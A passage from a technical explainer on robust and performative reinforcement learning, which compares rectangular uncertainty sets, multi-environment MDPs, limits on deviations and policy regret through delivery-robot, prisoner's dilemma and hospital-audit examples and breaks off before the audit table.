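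Any stationary policy has a worst-case average of 0. If it guesses 1 with some probability each day, nature always picks 0 and the game eventually freezes on a wrong guess. If it never guesses 1, nature always picks 1. The planner can do better by tossing a coin on the first day to decide whether to guess 1 that day or never. This earns 1/2 on average against any fixed nature. But if nature picks 0 on the first day and 1 from then on, the average falls to 0, so the guarantee doesn't hold against an adaptive opponent. For sa-rectangular sets, the best guarantee is the same against fixed and adaptive opponents, even for long-run averages.

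### When does dynamic programming survive?

Wang and colleagues studied how these results depend on what each side knows. The planner and nature may each use the whole history, only the current state and the time, or only the current state. Across the nine pairings, each examined in four settings, the robust Bellman equation gives the planner's correct best guarantee in 31 of the 36 cases.

| Setting | Pairings that work | Pairings that fail |
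|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular set | 9 of 9 | None |
| Convex s-rectangular set, planner can randomise | 9 of 9 | None |
| Non-convex s-rectangular set, planner can randomise | 7 of 9 | Nature uses only the state, and the planner also uses the time or the history |
| s-rectangular set, planner can't randomise | 6 of 9 | The same two, and the case where the planner uses the history and nature only the state and time |

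In all five failures, the planner has more information than nature. According to Wang and colleagues, dynamic programming fails where the planner could learn about its adversary by trying actions and watching the results. The robust Bellman equation assumes the worst case again at every visit to a state, so it ignores what earlier visits revealed.

Their most surprising counterexample has a planner that remembers nothing and only knows what time it is. It starts in a state I, where nature has fixed one of two kernels:

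- Under the first kernel, action a₁ leaves the planner in I, and a₂ either leaves it there or takes it to a good state, with equal probability.
- Under the second kernel, a₁ leads to the good state or to a worthless one with equal probability, and a₂ either leaves the planner in I or takes it to the worthless state.

The planner takes a₁ at the first step and a₂ at the second. If it is still in I at the second step, nature must have chosen the first kernel, because under the second kernel a₁ always leads out of I. The planner can therefore infer from the time step and the current state what it would otherwise have had to remember. From the third step, the policy goes back to randomising. It guarantees a return of 1.2, while the robust Bellman equation gives only 1.

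Learning doesn't explain all five failures equally well. In the case where the planner can't randomise and nature's choices can depend on the time step, Wang and colleagues' counterexample starts by sending the planner through one of two states at random. That state reveals nothing about nature, but a planner that remembers it can use it as a coin toss that nature can't see. It takes one action forever if it passed through the first state, and the other action forever if it passed through the second. With γ = 0.9, this raises the planner's guarantee from about −3.84 to 0.

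This matters in practice because randomising isn't always acceptable. Wang and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where assigning treatments by lottery may be illegal or unethical. If the planner can't randomise, a convex set no longer guarantees that dynamic programming works, unless the set is also sa-rectangular or nature knows at least as much as the planner.

### What does the game leave out?

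The equivalent game is always zero-sum, so the losses that give the corridor's pedestrian a reason to avoid a standoff don't appear in it.

Wang and colleagues suggest using a history-dependent nature to stand in for rival bidders in online advertising auctions. An agent trained in second-price auctions, where it can safely bid what an advert is worth to it, may then have to compete in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. Its rivals may study its past bids and adjust theirs, and how they learn could be too complicated to model. A robust planner can allow for this adaptation without modelling it. But the rivals want cheap advertising space, whereas a worst-case nature would have them overpay for an advert just to keep the agent from getting it.

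The guarantee also doesn't cover moves outside the set. If the prankster never yields, a robot that goes earns −0.8 per trip instead of the 3.52 it planned for.

The set also does not change when the planner's policy changes people's habits. If only 10 percent of the staff still yield after a month of detours, going is worth 0.28, but the set still excludes any value below 3.52.

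## What if behaviour is linked across situations or across actors?

A driver who cuts in at one junction will probably do so at the next. A planner that ignores such links between situations is usually too cautious, because it prepares for combinations of behaviour that no real person would show. Ignoring links between people can make a planner too confident, because colleagues who talk to each other may all change their behaviour at once.

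### Ten junctions and one driver

Suppose a delivery robot meets the same van driver at ten junctions on its route. A courteous driver always gives way, so the robot should go first. A pushy driver never does, so the robot should wait. The robot scores 1 for the right choice at each junction and 0 for the wrong one, with no discounting.

If the driver's type never changes, the robot can toss a coin at the first junction, see what the driver does and choose correctly at the other nine. Its expected total is 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 against either type. No policy can guarantee a higher expected total, because the robot has no information about the driver's type when it chooses at the first junction.

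If nature may pick a new type at each junction, the robot can't learn anything about the next meeting from the driver's past behaviour. It can then do no better than toss a coin every time, which guarantees 5. The guarantee is also 5 if nature may randomise at each meeting, because every policy averages 5 against a driver who gives way at random half the time.

Rectangular planning gives 5 even when the driver's type is fixed. If each junction is a separate state, a rectangular set that includes both types must also include a driver who is courteous at the first six junctions and pushy at the last four. If the junctions are ten visits to a single state, the set can contain only the two fixed types and still be s-rectangular. But Grand-Clément shows that the robust Bellman equation has the same solution for such a set as for the larger set that includes all mixtures of its kernels. The equation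 therefore gives the same answer for a driver with a fixed type as for one who tosses a coin at every junction.

Learning about someone is useful only if their behaviour in one place narrows down what they might do in another. A rectangular set rules this out, so after observing a person at nine junctions, the robot still has to prepare for everything it initially thought they might do at the tenth.

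Learning helps even if the driver isn't perfectly consistent. If each type acts in character 80 percent of the time, a robot that follows the majority of what it has seen scores about 7.2 on average over the ten junctions, compared with 8 if it knew the type from the start. More meetings also help, because with perfectly consistent drivers the robot loses half a point by having to learn the type, whether there are ten junctions or a hundred. Wang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a nature that keeps one kernel. Their policy learns from the whole history, and its guarantee approaches the best possible as the discount factor approaches 1.

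### Planning over a list of types

A multi-environment MDP is a natural model of a person with a fixed type. It is a finite list of MDPs with the same states but different transition probabilities. The planner looks for one policy that works in every environment, without knowing which one it is in. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) studies a version where the planner also can't fully observe the current state. The environment stays fixed, and the planner gradually rules out environments that don't fit its observations.

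An alternative is to give each type a prior probability and maximise the average return, but the same paper warns that an arbitrary prior can hide poor results in one of the environments. Suppose the prior is that 90 percent of drivers are courteous. The robot then goes first at the first junction, for an expected return of 9.9. Against a pushy driver it gets only 9, while tossing a coin at the first junction would have given it 9.5. The gap would be much larger if going first against a pushy driver caused a crash.

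Planning over a list of types can take a lot of memory and computation. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) shows that a policy certain to eventually reach a target in every environment may need memory that grows exponentially with the number of environments. Intuitively, a planner may have to remember which types are still possible, and ten types can leave 1,023 different shortlists.

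If the planner also can't fully observe the state, maximising the worst-case reward over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, according to *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026). PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and most researchers think they are harder. But the partially observed problem with a single environment is also PSPACE-complete, so the list of types doesn't move the problem into a harder class.

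In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025) developed exact and approximate algorithms and used them to solve extended versions of standard test problems. They suggest that such lists can come from experts who disagree about how to model a problem. For a robot among people, one expert might think drivers yield out of politeness and another that they yield only to large vehicles.

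### What if the driver is pretending?

One use of multi-environment MDPs in robotics is to represent an obstacle whose position the robot doesn't know. Unlike an obstacle, a driver might want to mislead the robot about what type of driver they are.

Suppose the tenth junction is worth 20 instead of 1. A robot that learns the type expects 0.5 + 8 + 20 = 28.5 from a driver who never changes. But a driver who wants the robot to fail can imitate one type for nine junctions and switch at the tenth, which leaves the robot with 8.5. Under the rectangular plan, the robot tosses a coin at every junction and is guaranteed an expected 4.5 + 10 = 14.5.

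The robot could also assume that the driver will switch at most once. It would then trust the driver's latest behaviour at the first nine junctions. At the tenth, it could trust the driver again if it had already seen a switch, and otherwise it would toss a coin. This plan guarantees 18.5 if the assumption is right.

| Robot's plan | Driver never switches | Driver switches at the tenth junction | Driver switches at every junction |
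|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the latest behaviour | 28.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Allow for one switch | 18.5 | 18.5 | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin every time | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 |

Persistence is therefore an assumption that a deceiver can exploit, though how much this matters depends on the stakes. When all ten junctions are worth 1, the learner loses only one point to a switch at the end and still scores 8.5, compared with 5 for the coin-tosser. Tossing a coin does better against this deceiver only if the last junction is worth more than 8. Even when it is worth 20, the learner scores more on average unless over 70 percent of drivers are planning to switch. That risk may be reasonable for a planner that aims for a high average return, but not for one that needs a guarantee.

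The van driver has to change behaviour at some point to gain from the deception, but some deceivers can gain while behaving consistently throughout. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies a leader who tries to learn a follower's payoffs from its responses. A strategic follower can consistently act as though it had different payoffs, so the leader learns the best policy against a follower with those payoffs instead of the real one.

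*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) examines the same problem in security games, where a defender allocates limited resources, such as patrols, and an attacker responds. In randomly generated games, defenders who used the paper's countermeasures did significantly better than those who ignored possible manipulation.

A pedestrian in the delivery robot's corridor could use the same trick. When the robot goes, the pedestrian loses 1 by pausing and an average of 5 by walking on. Suppose the pedestrian keeps walking on until the robot infers that this person doesn't mind standoffs and starts taking the detour. The pedestrian loses 4 more in each encounter than by pausing, but avoids a loss of 1 with every later detour. The pedestrian gains overall if each encounter leads to more than four detours, and never has to stop pretending not to mind standoffs. Worst-case planning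 doesn't help the robot here, because the robust robot takes the detour from the first day.

### What if several people act together?

Suppose a robot has to cross a hall with three exits, and a different person looks after each one. Each person keeps their exit closed 5 percent of the time, and the robot gets stuck only if all three are closed. If the three people decide independently, this happens 0.05³ = 0.0125 percent of the time, or once in 8,000 crossings. If they coordinate, it can happen up to 5 percent of the time, or once in 20 crossings, even though each person's record looks the same in both cases.

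Suppose a rescue counts as a loss of 100 and avoiding the hall as a loss of 1. If the three people act independently, the expected loss from crossing is only 0.0125, so the robot should cross. If they coordinate, the expected loss can be as high as 5, and the robot should stay away.

This error comes from how the planner builds the set, not from rectangularity. If the planner estimates a separate probability for each person and multiplies them, it rules out coordination before nature makes any choice. S-rectangularity only separates nature's choices in different states, and all three people act in the same state.

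To fix this, the planner builds the set from joint behaviour. It uses μ(b₁,b₂,b₃|s), the probability of each combination of actions in state s, instead of three separate probabilities, and includes every joint distribution that matches the individual 5 percent rates. Matching those rates imposes linear constraints, so the set is convex. The set can also be s-rectangular, in which case the robust Bellman equation still works.

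Joint behaviour takes more work to describe. Three people with two options each have eight combinations of actions, but twenty people have more than a million. The planner may also become too cautious, since the set always allows perfect coordination. Narrowing the set requires data on how people behave together, and data on pairs isn't enough. Even if every pair acts independently, so that any two exits are both closed 0.25 percent of the time, all three could be closed 0.25 percent of the time, which is 20 times the rate for three fully independent people.

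Measuring the joint rate directly takes many observations. The robot would need about 3,000 independent crossings without a triple closure to establish with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent. Even then, the data wouldn't cover people who start coordinating later, or copies of one AI model that all change after the same update.

People can also coordinate across situations, for example if the staff agree on how to treat the robot throughout the building. A rectangular set of joint behaviours still gives a valid guarantee, because it includes the worst that the group can do in each place. But with such a set, the robot can't use what happens in the lobby to predict what the same group will do on the stairs. To make that prediction, it has to treat each possible agreement as a separate type.

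### Limiting how often nature may deviate

Some models keep part of the link between situations without listing every type. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) starts from a nominal model, the planner's best estimate, and lets nature deviate from it at most D times. With people, this could mean that most encounters are ordinary and a few go badly.

The difficulty depends on when nature chooses. If it has to pick the deviating states in advance, finding the best policy is NP-hard, even when the uncertainty in each state is just a line between two points. It becomes tractable if only the rewards are uncertain. If nature can instead choose as events unfold, and the planner sees each deviation after it happens, the planner can work backwards from the end. It only has to add the number of deviations nature has left, d, to the state:

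v_t(s,d) = max over a of min { q_t(s,d,a,p⁰,r⁰), min over (p,r) in 𝒰_s of q_t(s,d−1,a,p,r) }

Here p⁰ and r⁰ are the nominal transition probabilities and rewards, and 𝒰_s is the set of alternatives in state s. The value q_t is the immediate reward plus the undiscounted expected value of the next state. At each step, nature either follows the nominal model and keeps its remaining deviations, or uses one to do more damage now. When none remain (d = 0), it must follow the nominal model. Computation grows only linearly with D.

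Mannor and colleagues tested this on a simulated shop that orders stock for 100 days. About ten customers come on a normal day, but twenty come on a rush day. A policy that allowed for a suitable number of rush days, such as the expected number, performed about as well as one based on the true probability of a rush. Policies that allowed for no rush days, or for a rush every day, did worse.

They also show how to choose D if deviations are independent. For 100 encounters that each have a 5 percent chance of deviating, their formula gives a limit of 13 with at least 99 percent confidence. But suppose there is a 5 percent chance that everyone involved has agreed to deviate, and otherwise no one does. Each encounter still has a 5 percent chance of deviating, but the planner's risk of exceeding the limit is now 5 percent instead of at most 1 percent, and when the limit is exceeded, all 100 encounters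 deviate.

The limit also links encounters in the wrong direction for people with habits. Each deviation leaves nature with fewer for later, so after a driver cuts in once, the planner expects less trouble at the remaining junctions, when it should expect more if the driver has a fixed type. With D = 1, the planner would treat a driver who has just cut in as harmless for the rest of the route.

Another problem is recognising a deviation. Mannor and colleagues suggest that a deviation may come with an outside signal, such as a storm, or may be very unlikely under the nominal model. Neither clue is likely to help with an ordinary pedestrian. If 30 percent of people normally walk on, the robot can't tell whether someone who does so is deviating.

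### Counting what could still happen

*Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (2016) generalises the limit on deviations. Nature's choices in the states already visited determine which choices remain possible in the states ahead. An uncertainty set is k-rectangular if those earlier choices can never lead to more than k different sets of remaining choices.

For an s-rectangular set, k = 1, because past choices never change what is possible later. With a limit of D deviations, k = D + 1, because the planner only needs to know how many are left. For the van driver with two types, k = 3, because the planner may consider both types possible, know the driver is courteous, or know the driver is pushy.

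The planner can use dynamic programming again by adding the current version to the state, which multiplies the number of states by at most k. In this model, nature picks the driver's type after seeing the robot's action, so it can make the robot's first choice wrong. The robot then guarantees 9 over the ten junctions, instead of the 9.5 it gets when the driver can't see its choice.

The planner must observe nature's choice of transition probabilities, though, not just the next state. This is possible with a driver who always gives way or never does. If each type acts in character only 80 percent of the time, seeing the driver give way once doesn't reveal the type, so the planner doesn't know which version of the remaining set applies. Grand-Clément calls this an important limitation. He adds that k can be very large for some sets, and that it is unclear how to extend the approach to problems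 without a fixed end.

### Sharing factors between situations

Suppose 90 percent of the people on the stairs are staff, compared with 20 percent in the lobby, and everyone else is a visitor. The robot knows these proportions but not how each group behaves. In an r-rectangular set, nature chooses one behaviour for staff and one for visitors, and each choice applies everywhere. The transition probabilities are

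P(s'|s,a) = Σ_i u_sa(i) · wⁱ(s')

where u_sa(i) is the known weight of group i and wⁱ is that group's unknown distribution over next states.

*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) shows that any uncertainty set can be written in this form if the factors may depend on one another, so the general version is as hard as the original problem. The r-rectangular version is easier because nature has to choose each factor independently. It therefore assumes independence between groups of people instead of between states.

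Each group also has to lead to the same next states with the same probabilities wherever the robot meets it. This is reasonable if the only next states are "across" and "stuck", but not if the next state also records where the robot is.

The link makes no difference when rewards don't depend on the next state. The worst behaviour for staff is then the same on the stairs as in the lobby, and the same is true for visitors, so the worst case can occur in both places at once.

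When rewards do depend on the next state, the link can matter even with a single factor. One of Grand-Clément's examples amounts to a robot that bets every day on whether a coworker will be in the same room tomorrow as today. The coworker picks the first of two rooms with the same unknown probability p each day. A wrong bet earns −1, while a correct bet earns 0 for "same" and 1 for "different".

With γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory guarantees about −3.33. A robot that remembers which room the coworker chooses first, and assumes from then on that it is their usual room, guarantees about −2.66. Learning about the coworker can therefore help the planner, but finding the worst case for a given policy can be NP-hard, even with one factor and no decisions for the planner to make.

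### Algorithms for non-rectangular sets

Kumar and colleagues show that a set that only caps the kernel's total distance from an estimate is a union of infinitely many sa-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the total among the state-action pairs. Once nature chooses a division, the rest of the problem is rectangular.

The worst kernel also has a simple form, in which nature shifts probability towards the same next states everywhere and only the size of the shift varies. The researchers used this to develop algorithms for evaluating a policy, which did much better than brute force in their experiments. The model suits a planner whose estimates are roughly right overall. But like the limit on deviations, it implies that worse behaviour in one place limits how bad behaviour can be elsewhere, whereas a habit would make bad behaviour in one place likely to recur in others.

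Li and colleagues allow more general links. Their planner describes the kernel with a set of parameters, and one parameter can affect many states. A single number could therefore represent how often a person yields at every junction. They give two ways to find the worst case for a policy:

- A randomised search moves towards worse kernels, with random jolts that stop it getting stuck. It finds the true worst case, but slowly.
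- A faster method is only approximate, and its possible error grows with how far the set is from being rectangular.

They combine policy evaluation with a method for improving the policy. The number of iterations needed to come within ε of the optimum is proportional to 1/ε⁴, so making the error ten times smaller can take 10,000 times as many.

If one or two parameters describe everyone's behaviour, the planner can avoid much of this work when it evaluates a policy. Trying 100 values of a single yielding rate takes only 100 ordinary evaluations. With ten separate parameters, trying every combination of 100 values for each would take 10²⁰ evaluations.

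Li and colleagues consider only stationary policies. In the van driver example, a robot restricted to such a policy can still guarantee only 5, even if its uncertainty set contains just the two fixed types. The robot can reach 9.5 only if the state also records how the driver behaved at an earlier junction.

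## What if people change their behaviour in response to the policy?

A robust planner uses the same uncertainty set for every policy it considers. But people who share a building with a robot change their behaviour as they get used to it, so the transition kernel depends on the robot's policy π and can be written P_π. In the folding formula, μ(b|s) becomes μ_π(b|s), the probability of each human action b in state s once people know π. The planner's actual return is then R(π, P_π).

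People can respond to what they expect a robot to do later or somewhere else, which goes further than a pedestrian seeing the robot's action before responding. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of human drivers who anticipate an autonomous car's driving style.

### Is the reaction inside the set?

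If the uncertainty set contains P_π for every policy π, the robust guarantee still holds:

R(π, P_π) ≥ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)

The drawback is that the planner ignores its own influence on people's behaviour. In the delivery robot's corridor, the set allowed between 40 and 90 percent of people to yield. Suppose 90 percent yield to a robot that always goes, because they have learned that it won't stop, but only 40 percent would yield to one that always takes the detour. Always going then earns 8.92 per trip. The robust planner values it at only 3.52, because it assumes a 40 percent yielding rate that a robot that always goes would never face. It therefore takes the detour for 5.9 and gives up about 3 per trip.

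The guarantee fails if the planner estimated the set under an older policy and the new reaction lies outside it. Suppose the robot has been crossing on one trip in twenty, and a careful survey puts the yielding rate between 80 and 90 percent. The planner concludes that going is worth at least 7.84 and switches to going every time. People who didn't mind an occasional stop get tired of stopping so often, and the yielding rate drops to 30 percent, which reduces the robot's payoff to 2.44.

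The survey correctly measured the kernel for the old policy, but its confidence level covers only sampling error in that kernel. A bigger survey could make things worse, because it would narrow the set around the old rate and make it less likely to include the new one.

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated from past data may not hold after a policy changes, because they partly reflect how people responded to past policies.

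### What happens if the planner keeps retraining?

An obvious remedy is to survey the corridor again after each change and plan again. *Performative Prediction* (2020) analysed this loop for predictive models whose predictions change the data they are later trained on. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to MDPs whose transitions and rewards both depend on the policy. In each round, the planner deploys a policy, observes the resulting environment and finds the best policy for it as though it were fixed:

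π_{t+1} = the π that maximises R(π, P_{π_t})

If this process stops, the planner has found a performatively stable policy, which is the best policy for the environment it produces. A performatively optimal policy has the highest R(π, P_π), which accounts for how the environment would differ under each policy.

The corridor example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose 90 percent of people would yield to a robot that never crosses, and this share falls steadily to 30 percent as the robot crosses more often.

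| Trips on which the robot goes | People who yield | Value of going | Average return per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 8.92 | 5.9 |
| 23% | 76% | 7.41 | 6.25 |
| 47% | 62% | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 100% | 30% | 2.44 | 2.44 |

Going on 23 percent of trips is optimal but not stable. At that point going looks better than the detour, so a planner that treats the yielding rate as fixed will go more often. The stable policy is to go on 47 percent of trips, where both actions are worth the same. It earns no more than never crossing.

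Retraining doesn't reach the stable policy here. A robot that starts by never crossing estimates that crossing would earn 8.92, so it switches to crossing every time. It then earns 2.44, switches back to the detour and repeats the cycle forever. Its average return is about 4.2, less than if it had never retrained.

If people instead yield more to a bolder robot, as in the example with 40 and 90 percent, retraining can get stuck. Always taking the detour and always going are both stable policies, so if the robot starts by taking the detour, every new survey will lead retraining to choose the detour again.

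Mandal and colleagues show that stable and optimal policies can differ even with a single state. Their example has two actions, a and b, and the planner takes a with probability θ. Action a gives a reward of ½ − εθ and b gives ½ + εθ, for a small positive ε. Always taking b is stable and gives an average reward of ½ per step. Setting θ to ¼ raises the average to ½ + ε/8, because occasionally taking the worse action, a, increases the reward from b.

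### When does retraining converge?

Mandal and colleagues prove convergence under two conditions. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure d, which gives the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. The first condition is that similar policies must produce similar environments:

‖r_d − r_d′‖ ≤ ε_r·‖d − d′‖ and ‖P_d − P_d′‖ ≤ ε_p·‖d − d′‖

The second is that the planner subtracts a penalty, (λ/2)·‖d‖², from its return. The penalty favours policies that spread their choices, so a small change in the environment leads to a small change of policy instead of a jump from never going to always going. With S states, retraining converges if

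λ > 12·S^{3/2}·(2ε_r + 5S·ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

Even with three states, γ = 0.9, no effect on rewards and an ε_p of only 0.01, this requires λ to exceed about 94,000. If rewards are around 1 per step, a penalty that large would far outweigh them, and the planner would mostly spread its choices evenly.

The experiments used a much smaller penalty weight, λ. One agent steered an actor through a grid, while followers could give up some reward to override its moves. The followers chose better options more often but not always, and β set how sharply they reacted. With λ = 1, retraining failed to settle when β was 200. With β = 10, it settled only if λ was large enough.

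A perfectly rational follower reacts as sharply as possible. In the corridor, the pedestrian's best response switches from walking on to yielding as soon as the robot proceeds in more than 20 percent of trips. No finite ε_p allows such a jump, so the proof excludes the kind of person that game theory usually assumes.

Later papers relaxed other assumptions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence result to a standard model of problems with very many states. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment depend on both its own previous state and the new policy, which is closer to how a workforce gets used to a machine.

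Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the smoothness condition. His planner draws a policy at random from a mixture before each episode. He proves that a simple learning rule always reaches a "locally" stable mixture, however abruptly the environment reacts. Local stability weighs possible improvements by how often the planner currently visits each state, and it can miss a better plan that changes several choices together.

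Suppose a robot must pass two doors, each with a red and a green button. The same colour opens both doors, and pressing the wrong button ends the run. Red is right in half the runs and green in the other half. A robot that presses at random gets through both doors a quarter of the time. Changing its choice at just one door doesn't help, but if it pressed red at both, it would get through half the time. Mandal builds a longer version in which the environment always picks the colour that is worse for the deployed policy, and proves that no mixture is stable against changes to the whole plan like this one.

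To get close to that stronger kind of stability, he assumes that every P_π lies within a distance ε_P of some reference kernel, which amounts to a fixed uncertainty set containing every possible reaction. The bound on the shortfall then levels off at γ·ε_P/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10 in total, so the bound is informative only if ε_P is below about 0.011.

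Mixtures also pose a practical problem around people, because the proofs assume that the environment responds to the particular policy drawn for each episode. Office workers don't know which policy the robot drew this morning, so they would more likely respond to the mixture as a whole.

All these methods aim for stability. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) instead gives the first polynomial-time method that reaches a performatively optimal policy. The method tries small variations of the current policy, lets the environment respond to each one, and moves in the direction that improves the actual return. It requires that the environment respond smoothly, that every state come up often enough, and that a penalty on the policy outweigh the environment's sensitivity to policy changes.

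Chen and Huang tested the method only in simulation, where trying a policy takes little time. The number of policies it has to evaluate grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the error it allows. In an office, each evaluation would mean running a new policy until people had adjusted to it.

### How should a planner measure what it lost?

Learning theorists judge a policy by its regret, which is how much less reward it received than the best fixed alternative would have. This difference depends on how the opponent would have responded to that alternative.

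Let f_t(π₁, …, π_t) be the opponent's response in episode t to all the policies the planner has used so far, and let V(π, μ) be the planner's expected return from policy π against response μ. External regret keeps the opponent's responses as they were:

External regret = max over π of Σ_t [ V(π, f_t(π₁, …, π_t)) − V(π_t, f_t(π₁, …, π_t)) ]

Policy regret replaces them with the responses that the alternative policy would have produced:

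Policy regret = max over π of Σ_t [ V(π, f_t(π, …, π)) − V(π_t, f_t(π₁, …, π_t)) ]

The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the planner plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the planner's previous move.

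Against tit-for-tat, a planner that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Tit-for-tat cooperates once and then defects 99 times. Against that fixed sequence, always cooperating would have earned only 3, so the planner's external regret is zero. But if the planner had cooperated from the start, tit-for-tat would have kept cooperating and the planner would have earned 300, so its policy regret is 196.

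External regret also penalises the better policy. A planner that always cooperates faces 100 cooperative moves, and defecting against them would have earned 500, so its external regret is 200. (These figures compare policies that make the same move every round. Cooperating until the last round and then defecting would earn 302.)

The robust planner makes the same choice as the planner with zero external regret. It assumes that the opponent could do anything in any round, so cooperating might earn 0, while defecting always earns at least 1. It therefore defects and is guaranteed 100. The guarantee is correct, but by relying on it the planner earns 196 less than it could have.

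*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about learning. When both players minimise external regret in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, their average play converges to mutual defection. In the paper's example, each player then earns a payoff of 0.2 per round, compared with 0.6 if both play tit-for-tat.

### When can a planner learn how others will react?

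Low policy regret is harder to achieve because the planner only sees how the opponent reacts to policies the planner has tried. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) worked out when it is achievable in Markov games.

| Opponent | Policy regret after T episodes |
|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | Can grow in proportion to T |
| Limited memory, response rule can change | Can grow as √T, with a factor exponential in the size of the problem |
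| Limited memory, fixed response rule | Can grow in proportion to T until the planner has tried almost every policy |
| Limited memory, fixed rule, similar responses to similar policies | At most about √T |

The proof for unlimited memory uses an opponent who remembers only the planner's first policy and punishes the planner forever if that policy was the wrong one. Once the planner finds out, it can't undo the damage. The planner's external regret in this example is zero.

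Even when the opponent's memory is limited, the number of episodes needed to learn a good policy can grow exponentially with the length of an episode if the opponent's response rule changes. In the hard case, the opponent ignores the planner altogether and switches among a few policies in an order the planner can't predict.

A fixed response rule with limited memory can still be arbitrary. Nguyen-Tang and Arora describe an opponent who responds generously to one secret policy and identically to all the others. The planner learns from a failed attempt only that the policy it tried wasn't the secret one. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps per episode, the planner has 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies to search, about a quadrillion.

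Their positive result adds a condition they call consistency. If two of the planner's policies do the same thing in a given state at a given step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there. The planner can then learn the opponent's response to each of its actions separately, and reuse it to evaluate a policy it has never tried.

For an opponent who responds only to the current policy, the bound on policy regret is

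H³S²AB + √(H⁵SA²B·T)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, and A and B the numbers of actions for the two sides. Since the total grows as √T, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

If the opponent remembers more than one of the planner's policies, the planner must change policy only rarely. After each change, it repeats the new policy until the old ones have dropped out of the opponent's memory, and ignores the data from that period. To do this, it needs to know an upper limit on how far back the memory goes. The performance bound is also worse if some situations are rare, because the planner gets few chances to see how the opponent behaves in them.

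These methods could take a long time to learn about people. Suppose an episode has 5 steps worth up to 1 each, with 10 states and 2 actions per side. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bound on average regret falls to 0.5 after about 1.2 million episodes, which would take 33 years at one trip per episode and 100 trips a day. The real number could be much smaller. But the lower bound of √(H³SA·T), which holds even for ordinary MDPs, suggests that the hardest problems of this size need around 10,000 episodes, or 100 days, even if people never change how they respond.

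### Do people meet these conditions?

Limited memory is plausible for minor annoyances, such as a robot making people wait, but less so for serious incidents, such as a robot running into somebody. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) replaces the sharp cut-off with a memory that fades. If each new episode makes up a tenth of the opponent's overall impression, then over a planned 10,000 episodes, the planner has to wait about 100 episodes for that impression to settle every time it changes policy.

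Liu and colleagues point out that the limit on memory has another weakness, because a player who remembers only the last round may still carry older information forward through its own actions. For example, someone who decides to stop yielding after a bad experience can keep refusing by copying what they did last round. In the setting Liu and colleagues study, this can make low regret impossible even when the player remembers only one round.

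They solve this by requiring older events to have exponentially less influence. For the simplest of their algorithms, which targets a weaker form of regret, the requirement is so strict that it almost rules out retaliation. In a two-player game, the probability of any move can change by a factor of at most 8/7, whatever happened before. An opponent who cooperates 80 percent of the time after cooperation must still cooperate at least 77 percent of the time after defection. Tit-for-tat, which goes from 100 percent cooperation to zero, is far outside this limit.

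Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for self-interested opponents, who would gain nothing by reacting arbitrarily. But an opponent who looks ahead can have good reason to violate consistency. Suppose a person at the bottom of a staircase is choosing between the stairs and the lift, and knows that the robot blocks the landing at the top. If the robot stops blocking the landing, the person will start taking the stairs. Consistency requires the person's choice at the bottom to stay the same, because the robot's policy there hasn't changed.

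This limits how far the result applies to Stackelberg games. A follower who best-responds to the planner's current policy has limited memory and a fixed response rule, so Nguyen-Tang and Arora can treat the Stackelberg problem as a case of policy regret. But if the follower also plans ahead, the √T guarantee may not apply.

Arora uses a smoothness condition instead. The opponent's response may depend on the planner's whole policy, but a small change in what the opponent expects the planner to do can cause only a small change in the response. He proves √T policy regret under this condition even when neither side can fully observe the state, and shows that no method can improve on √T in general. His planner divides the episodes into blocks. At the start of each block, it picks the most favourable model that fits its data, then follows the best policy for that model until the block ends. It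 has to end a block early if new data contradict the model, because otherwise it could keep using a bad model for a large share of the episodes.

A smooth response is more plausible for a crowd than for one person. An individual may switch from walking on to yielding at some point, but if that point varies from person to person, the share who yield changes gradually. Averaging no longer smooths the response when people act together. An email telling staff not to give way to the robot could change the yielding rate overnight, with no change in the robot's policy.

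The hardest condition to accept is that people respond by a fixed rule. People are often curious about a new robot at first and later bored or irritated by it, so the same policy can get different reactions in its first week and its twentieth. People also learn what they can get away with, especially around a cautious robot. Arora lists opponents whose response rule changes over time as an open problem.

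## How do the two formulations compare on the same problem?

An auditing problem with two choices on each side is small enough to solve exactly with both formulations. Changing its payoffs afterwards shows where each solution fails.

Suppose a hospital employee can open patients' records and is sometimes tempted to do so without a good reason. The hospital either audits the access or trusts the employee. The employee either complies or cheats, without knowing whether the hospital will audit. *Audit Games* (2013) models hospital audits similarly. In the table, the hospital's payoff comes first and the employee's second.

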